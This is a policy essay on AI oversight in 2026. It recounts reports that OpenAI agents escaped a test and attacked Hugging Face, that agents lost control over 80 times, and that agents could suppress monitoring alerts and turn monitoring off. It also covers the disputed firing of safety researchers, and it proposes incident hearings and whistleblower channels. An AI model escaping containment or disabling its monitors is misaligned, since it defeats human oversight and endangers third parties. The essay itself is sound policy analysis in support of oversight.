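In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums", where executives, academics and campaigners talked to senators in private. Executives may speak more frankly about weaknesses if competitors and hackers aren't listening, but outsiders had no public record to check.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified publicly to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He said there were long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. His testimony gave outsiders a specific claim to raise with OpenAI, but it doesn't seem to have led to a quick correction, since the reported transfer of engineers to security work came almost two years later.

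### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports this account in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, drawing on a letter in which House Democrats cite the New York Times. The lawmakers add that OpenAI didn't mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

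If the account is right, two employees warned people who had the power to fix a real hazard, but those people did not fix it in time. A hotline or a law against retaliation might not have helped, because the warning had already reached the right people.

OpenAI built new monitors only after the attack, moving toward what the employees had asked for. In October it said that when it replayed the incident, the monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is some evidence that the monitoring the employees wanted could have prevented the attack, but it is not a fair test because OpenAI's engineers knew what the attack looked like when they built the monitors.

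### METR's investigation

OpenAI also invited an outside evaluator, the nonprofit METR, to investigate. The inquiry was carried out by two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at another nonprofit, Redwood Research, who had publicly called for an inquiry. OpenAI staff disagreed about the scope, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property away from outsiders, while Tomek Korbak, the company's main technical contact for METR, worried that the investigators would see too little. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry.

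The team began with two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three attended throughout, that is about 144 working hours, compared with the 1,950 that the NRC estimates for an average petitioner in a contested nuclear case. They may have worked much longer elsewhere, and they could read logs of what the agents had done, which is better evidence than most petitioners get. But there was too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong or missing key details.

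METR published its report in late August, and Korbak credits the investigators with revealing the scale of the incident. The report also had consequences OpenAI couldn't control. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, was shaken by it and resigned within days, warning publicly that AI might wipe out humanity.

METR's effect on OpenAI's internal practices is much harder to determine. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But OpenAI was conducting its own investigation at the same time, and the attack alone gave it strong reason to act.

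### Three dismissals in 2026

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the safety researchers Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. A week later OpenAI fired the three in simultaneous meetings, according to Hindustan Times.

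All three had been prominent critics of the industry's direction. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on preserving the chain of thought, and both had warned colleagues about designs that would hide it. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development.

The researchers made their case in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts and interviews. The table lists the reasons they say the company gave them.

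| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, and using disappearing messages | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first |
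| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally why he was fired, without details of what he had said or when, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for raising concerns about losing the ability to monitor models. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt, whom Balesni says the investigators suspected, also denies being The Information's source.

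OpenAI rejects this explanation. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express quotes, its research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal, the messaging app the researchers used to talk to Greenblatt, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

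OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings or said which rules the three broke or what the further breach was. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. That policy is reasonable in most cases and sometimes protects the employee, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the company's denial.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the reasons were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at once. The differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because investigators who search several people's phones and email for one leak can easily find several unrelated breaches. But they might find a breach on almost any phone they searched, and after a leak about hidden reasoning they would look first at the people who cared most about hidden reasoning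 and talked most to outsiders. Safety advocates could therefore be at greater risk of dismissal even if no manager wanted to punish their views.

Comparing how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things would help test its account. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. OpenAI's account would be less credible if many of his colleagues used them with outsiders and kept their jobs, and more credible if the company had dismissed people with no interest in safety for similar conduct.

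In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi writes that most outsiders who commented publicly believed the researchers, and attributes this to OpenAI's track record, including Aschenbrenner's case. Their reaction is evidence of how much the public trusts OpenAI, but not of what happened in September.

### What changed after the dismissals

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute and nobody has surveyed the staff, but the fear would be understandable whichever side's account is true. Employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are obeying it. The law might not protect even an employee who reports a real danger to an evaluator.

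The researchers asked OpenAI to go ahead with embedding outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning visible and to set out how staff may work with safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. Anthropic partly met the last recommendation in October, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access". It told its own employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, which it considered too likely to leak. Knowing these exceptions gives employees a much better idea of what they may say.

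Constantin reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply, but a committee can, and Democrats will control the House committees from January.

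### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview |
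| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest training run based on reinforcement learning (trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that these terms fall short of Altman's September pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

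Apollo's agreement gives it some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, so readers can at least see where the evidence has gaps.

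Outside pressure probably contributed to the agreements, but no single challenge clearly caused them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats them as an admission that politics forced OpenAI to act, which goes further than OpenAI's statement that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord. Altman had made his pledge before the accord. Balesni says assessors were already negotiating over access in the week he left, so the argument over his dismissal didn't start the process.

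### Complaints under SB 53 and California's lawsuit

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law, SB 53, within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "High" for cyber capability. The group argued that OpenAI's published safety framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The group had no access to OpenAI's internal tests, so it had to base its case on what OpenAI had published, and a company can always dispute the meaning of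 a rule it wrote. The complaint did not delay the model, which had already been released.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, took stronger action over the attack on Hugging Face. His office announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing", that its testing was a public nuisance, and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were under strict control while it missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major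 AI lab has identified.

*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The other remedies matter more. Bonta wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure testing, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue.

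Bonta is using some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, he cites the company's October report that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, and a research report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. If publishing an embarrassing result helps the state win in court, a careful lawyer may advise the next company to publish less. The state can reduce that risk by also punishing companies that conceal problems, and a lawsuit lets it demand documents that companies would never have volunteered.

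Bonta's investigation might have contributed to the outside assessments, since it had been public since September. His suit can't have caused them, because OpenAI had already been negotiating them for weeks and announced them the day he filed it.

### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI also subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a demand for his private messages about the bill and about OpenAI, which he called intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode denied that Musk was funding it.

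Even a legitimate subpoena can frighten a small organisation, which has to pay a lawyer to answer it. Calvin kept criticising the company, and thezvi quotes him in November 2026 calling the details of METR's new assessment "extremely narrow". But his example doesn't show how many other groups decided to avoid the risk.

### A draft bill at Anthropic

Public criticism also seems to have influenced Anthropic, which had been privately circulating a draft federal bill on AI. As Wiblin describes it, the bill would have let the government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent. Each order would have expired after 45 days, and the government would have had to prove its whole case again to renew it. The bill would also have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report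 incidents.

After the text leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled it better. The criticism very likely caused the promised rewrite, because Anthropic was responding to it directly. As Wiblin understood the company's position, states would be able to set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but still couldn't halt a model themselves.

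Wiblin thinks such campaigns have a "pretty remarkable" record for the effort involved. He argues that many people at AI companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies fear losing staff who conclude their employer is doing harm. That fear could explain why OpenAI dropped its exit agreements so quickly. But Wiblin is arguing for more campaigns and doesn't count the ones that failed, so his examples can't show how often pressure works.

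### Counting reports

California should soon publish the first official counts. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to produce a yearly anonymised summary of reports from covered employees, and the Office of Emergency Services to do the same for critical safety incidents. A low count of employee reports in the first summary would be hard to interpret, because the law covers few people and several of the best-known insiders of the past three years took their concerns to executives, Congress or the press instead.

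## Fitting hearings and reporting to the speed of AI development

A new US reactor gets a licence for 40 years, so a few months spent deciding who may object to it are a small part of that time. AI models replace each other much faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

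The table compares nuclear hearings with that seven-week lead.

| Process | Time | Number of seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting an intervenor, NRC's March 2026 proposal | 67 days | 1.4 |
| Mandatory hearing on the Hermes 2 test reactor, mostly on paper | 10 weeks | 1.4 |
| Admitting an intervenor, older deadlines | 137 days | 2.8 |
| Admitting an intervenor, older rules in practice | about 165 days | 3.4 |
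| Whole contested case under the final rule, except the simplest | 11 to 13.5 months | 7 to 8 |

The March proposal would allow 30 days to request a hearing, 10 to answer, 7 to reply and 20 to decide, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut*. The final rule also speeds up admission, and boards can extend its deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances, according to the National Law Review. The Hermes 2 figure comes from Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, which was written for a group that wants the NRC to license reactors faster.

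If a group had petitioned against GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, the older nuclear deadlines would have given a board until 27 April 2026 to decide whether to admit the group. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI's list of release dates.

A late ruling could still be useful, because customers keep using a model after a better one comes out, and the next model may have the same weakness. But it would come too late for a danger that arises before release. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that someone could steal or misuse a model that a company uses only internally, and that a powerful enough model might escape during training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when a hearing on whether to release the model might not yet have started.

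### What could a hearing attach to?

A six-week hearing before each model release would use up most of a typical seven-week lead, even though release seems the natural equivalent of licensing a reactor. Developers would resist such a hearing fiercely and would have reason to pay off any challenger who could prolong it.

A developer's safety framework is a better subject for a hearing than an individual model because it doesn't have to change with every model. Outsiders could dispute which tests the company runs, which results should make it stop and what the wording means. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. A hearing could have fixed that kind of problem in advance. Nuclear intervenors also seem to have achieved more by influencing general rules than by fighting individual plants. But that is only an analogy, and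 a company may not follow even a good framework.

Such a hearing could be less formal than a trial. Finan recommends informal "legislative-style" hearings for nuclear disputes about law or policy, and trial-like hearings only for disputes about facts that require cross-examination. She cites an estimate from Idaho National Laboratory that informal hearings would take a few months instead of a year or more. She also recommends that the NRC's reactor experts do "delta-only" reviews, which cover only what has changed since an earlier approval. A regulator could review amendments to a framework the same way. This approach would work badly for the models themselves. Reactor parts that aren't modified stay the same, but further training can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody planned.

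A yearly audit would let outsiders question the auditor in public about what she checked. At the recent pace, though, the lead would change hands about seven times between audits. Yearly audits therefore suit lasting practices, such as who can switch off the monitoring, better than the properties of a particular model.

If a regulator approved training runs in advance, as *Certified Safe* proposes, outsiders could object before a model exists. The developer's application would include a forecast of the model's abilities. To avoid a hearing on every run, the regulator could approve a class of runs, such as all those that use the same safeguards and no more than a set multiple of the computing power it last approved. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that developers' policies called for new tests each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a factor of two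 at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. During a sixteenfold increase, a regulator would hold four hearings if it copied OpenAI's interval, two if it copied Anthropic's and one if it copied Google DeepMind's. Class approval would need a licensing law that the United States doesn't have, and the forecast might be wrong.

A hearing has the most precise question to answer when it follows a serious incident, as aviation accident investigations do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that governments collect reports of harm from AI, partly because existing regulators may already have the power to deal with some of it. For catastrophic risks, near misses should count as incidents too. If serious incidents led to hearings, developers would have a reason to call them minor, so the regulator should also be able to open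 an inquiry after an insider's report.

Framework hearings and incident hearings would probably work best together. Framework hearings could be slow and broad because they would not delay any model. Incident hearings would have to be fast because the developer might be about to repeat the mistake.

### An illustrative six-week inquiry

Suppose a developer's agents get out of a sealed test environment and reach another company's computers. No government has adopted the timetable below, and its day counts are invented.

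| Day | Step | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reports the escape, and the regulator orders it to keep all its logs | Incident-reporting laws |
| 1 | The regulator publishes one notice that describes the escape in general terms and invites objections | Nuclear licensing |
| 2 | The regulator sets interim conditions: released models stay available, but the developer may not repeat the test without an outside monitor | FRONTIER Act's provisional suspensions, in a milder form |
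| 10 | The filing window closes; each objection must state one claim, the evidence for it and the correction sought | Nuclear contentions |
| 12 | The developer answers | Nuclear licensing, with a shorter deadline |
| 14 | A panel of one lawyer and two engineers chooses the objections it will hear, and renews, changes or lifts the interim conditions | Nuclear licensing boards |
| 15–27 | Experts with security clearance read the logs and watch the developer reproduce the failure | METR's inquiry at OpenAI |
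| 28–29 | The panel questions witnesses in public, except about details that would help an attacker | Accident hearings |
| 35 | The panel publishes its decision and reasons | Deadline invented |
| 42 | The regulator decides any appeal, and the interim conditions end unless the decision extends them | Deadline invented |

The single notice on day 1 is modeled on a recent change at the NRC. According to Morgan Lewis, NRC staff may now announce in one notice that they have accepted an application, that a mandatory hearing will take place, and that outsiders may ask for a contested hearing.

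Six weeks is optimistic. The Hermes 2 hearing took ten weeks even though it was mostly on paper and had no opponent. METR reported on the Hugging Face attack within about two months, but it didn't have to hear objections or write a legally binding decision. The hearing on the Boeing door plug accident lasted only two days, but took place seven months after the accident. The inquiry might be faster, mainly because it would cover one failure and the developer would already have the logs, but a regulator would have to try it to find out.

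If an AI law copied the nuclear rule that only admitted parties can go to court, anyone who missed the ten-day filing deadline would lose the right to sue as well as the hearing. The law could avoid this by letting people with a good reason for filing late ask a court to review the panel's decision.

A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the panel misses it. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress later raised the limit to 180 days. If the interim conditions always ended on day 42, the developer could gain by handing over its logs late. If they lasted until the panel finished, a challenger could gain by continuing to file evidence. The regulator could discourage both by extending the conditions one day for each day the developer is late and refusing late evidence from challengers.

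### Who would take part?

The NRC estimates 1,950 hours of work for an average petitioner, or about six weeks of full-time work for eight people. A case about one incident should need less, but few volunteer groups could find even three suitable experts at a day's notice. Reimbursing a group after the decision, as California does in utility cases, wouldn't help it find them in time. A faster hearing therefore favours organisations that already have staff, usually the developer.

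*Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (Scorah and Petras, 2026) describes whom a developer included when it had to act quickly and chose the participants itself. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarming hacking abilities, so before a public release the company brought in 12 technology and finance companies and 40 other organisations to prepare for the risk. Scorah and Petras write that Anthropic included no civil society group or labour union. They run an alliance for such groups, so they have an interest in the matter. Anthropic also had a good reason to start with companies that could repair vulnerable software, but no participant was responsible for asking whether Anthropic's own precautions were adequate.

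A permanent public advocate could do that job. Legislators would give the office its own engineers and lawyers, a right to join any framework or incident hearing, and access to confidential material. The office would not need to show an injury to appear before the panel, because the constitutional test for standing applies to federal courts, not agencies, though appealing to a federal court could be harder. With 40 staff at an average cost of $400,000 a year, the office would cost $16 million a year, which five large developers could pay through a levy of $3.2 million each.

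The evidence for an advocate is indirect, because the research on consumer advocates measured prices, not accidents. The citizens' council in Alaska is a closer comparison, though it advises on tankers and oil terminals that its members can visit.

Private groups should also keep a right to take part. Some will understand subjects that the advocate's staff don't, such as hospital computer systems, and they can object if the advocate becomes too friendly with the companies. The advocate could lend them its cleared experts, so that a group with a good question would not need its own secure computer.

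### Secrets, security and delay

Developers will object that their rivals could learn trade secrets from a hearing. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, suggest giving details of a model's architecture, data and training only to governments. Test results, near misses, dangerous abilities and safeguards would also be reported to other developers and to independent experts who can keep the information secure. These reports would be enough for many disputes, since an expert usually doesn't need to know how a company trained its agents to tell from the logs whether they got out of a test.

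Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap, and the overlap includes some of the most important questions. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had worried about designs that hide a model's reasoning. Such designs are both a trade secret and a safety problem. An advocate barred from seeing the architecture could not assess that danger, so it would need a way to ask the panel for specific design information. The advocate's staff could read this information on the developer's premises without making copies.

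Security is a more serious concern, because a company can recover from losing a trade secret more easily than the public can recover from the theft of a dangerous model. A public description of an escape might also help others to cause one. The timetable therefore closes part of the hearing, and nobody outside the company needs a copy of the model. Letting in ten cleared people also seems to add only a modest risk compared with the risk from existing staff, if William Saunders was right that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could once have stolen its best models. But foreign spies would soon learn the ten people's names. The advocate would need security as good as the developer's, which is expensive, and the public would find the closed part of the record harder to trust.

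The usual complaint about hearings is that opponents use them to cause delay. Orrick's criticism of the NRC's 2004 reforms is a reason to be sceptical of any new law that promises speed. In the six-week inquiry, challengers would have less to gain from delay because the developer could keep selling its released models. They would have more to gain if the interim conditions stopped an important test or training run. The panel should therefore impose only conditions that match the suspected fault. It should also publish any settlement, so that everyone can see whether a challenger withdrew in return for a better safeguard or a donation.

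An advocate could also come to serve the developers it is supposed to question. Its engineers might hope for jobs at those companies, which could pay them far more. A waiting period before they could take such jobs would help, but would also put off some good applicants. Politicians could also threaten the advocate, as they did Wisconsin's public intervenor. Fixing the levy for many years in advance, on the model of the Alaskan council's long-term funding contract, would offer some defence, though a later legislature could still repeal it.

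None of these safeguards would produce more people who understand frontier models. The NRC, already short of experienced staff, would lose nearly 200 more full-time jobs under the White House's 2027 budget proposal, according to FedScoop. An AI regulator would face the same shortage while competing for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. It could borrow academics for single cases and keep each case narrow. Evaluators such as METR have the right skills, but they rely on developers for access, so some might hesitate to judge those developers. The shortage of experts may be the hardest objection to answer, because a panel that doesn't understand the logs can't reach a sound decision, however much time it has.

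### Four channels for insiders

The six-week inquiry starts when the developer reports its own incident. If the developer doesn't report it, the regulator will probably depend on an insider to learn about it. The table compares four ways to bring out what that person knows.

| Channel | Best suited to | What the regulator must do within days | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent confidential scheme | Mistakes and near misses | Act on urgent alerts without asking who reported them | Mixed results on railways; otherwise analogy with aviation |
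| Regulator's hotline | A danger that is still present | Have a cleared engineer assess the report and order the company to keep its logs | Studies of workplace safety complaints |
| Protected contact with evaluators | A technical worry that needs an expert | Take over if the evaluator confirms the danger or loses access | Almost none; cases at AI companies show only the need |
| Rewards | Deliberate concealment | Record who reported first, and secure proof before it disappears | Studies of fraud |

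A confidential scheme would fill a gap. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI established, contained more than 2,000 reports in 2024, but Kolt and colleagues note that it covered actual harm from deployed systems and left out near misses. The aviation scheme would be difficult to copy, because pilots report partly so that the FAA will waive its penalty for their mistakes. AI researchers have no licence to lose, so they would want the waiver from their employers. The railway scheme is therefore a better model, because the railway companies promised not to punish workers.

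Hiding the source would also be harder. A bulletin about "a misread chart at a large airport" could have come from any of thousands of pilots. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a bulletin about an unusual training method might identify both the company and the team. The scheme could combine several reports before publishing the lesson, but it would have to pass urgent ones to the regulator immediately.

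A hotline is simpler, but someone competent has to answer it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests learning from CRITIC, the system US agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. This shows how quickly a government can pass on a warning, but not how well anyone acted on it. Her proposal was also for a government-run project, where the people sending and receiving warnings work for the same employer.

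Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model suggests that acting quickly on a report can expose the person who made it, unless the regulator also inspects at other times. If the regulator already made unannounced checks every two weeks or so, a visit after a report would not stand out much. This would require more inspectors than acting only on reports.

Protected contact with evaluators would help a researcher who isn't sure whether what she saw is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear whistleblower protections and "safe harbors" that shield evaluators from legal trouble for testing a model. A safe harbor for an evaluator doesn't protect an employee who talks to the evaluator. A legislature could cover both by publishing a list of approved evaluators and treating a report to any of them as a report to the regulator. In return, evaluators would have to tell the regulator about an urgent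 danger within a day. Scorah and Petras would go further and build secure channels from insiders to state attorneys general, journalists and lawyers. Adding recipients would make it harder for a company to suppress a warning, but it would also create more ways for dangerous details to leak.

Rewards based on fines would be too small under current law. A 30% share of the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 would be $300,000, half of what the engineer in the earlier example expected to lose by reporting. A fixed payment of, say, $1 million for proof that a company had disabled its monitoring would cover that loss, if she was fairly sure of getting it. The regulator could take a year to pay, but it would have to record her claim and copy the evidence within days, because the company could switch the monitoring back on and deny having disabled it.

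If a legislature could adopt only one of the four measures, a hotline with expert staff would probably be the best choice, because the other three also depend on a regulator that can act on the reports it receives. Protected contact with evaluators would cost little to add.

### From an inside report to a public answer

The channels would be more useful if they led to hearings. Suppose a researcher calls the hotline to say that agents have twice escaped from a test and that her company hasn't reported the escapes. A cleared engineer questions her the same day, and the regulator orders the company to preserve its logs as part of a routine check. If the logs confirm them, the regulator publishes a notice and the six-week timetable begins.

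The panel would still need to trust evidence from someone it can't identify. The appeal board at Diablo Canyon rejected anonymous affidavits. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes having a surrogate argue an internal dissenter's case so that the dissenter can stay anonymous. The public advocate could play this role at a hearing. One of its lawyers would meet the researcher, check her job and access, and confirm to the panel that she was in a position to know. The developer couldn't cross-examine her, so the panel should use her account only to find documents and logs, and base its decision on those.

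At the hearing, the company might say that it has fixed the leak and that a new monitor detects any escape within ten minutes. Because it has to make these claims in public, people who know nothing about the original report can test them. An academic might point out that the company's published research describes agents that can turn such monitors off. A security firm might have a record of suspicious traffic that began three hours before the company says the agents got out.

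The company's other employees would also read the answer. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a matter it handles is generally a crime, so if the company lied in its answer, an engineer who knows that the monitor missed an escape last week could report a crime as well as a danger. Most American whistleblower laws would not have protected her before the company answered, because no rule required the monitor. A public answer could therefore prompt another report from inside the company and give the person who makes it better legal protection than the first researcher had.
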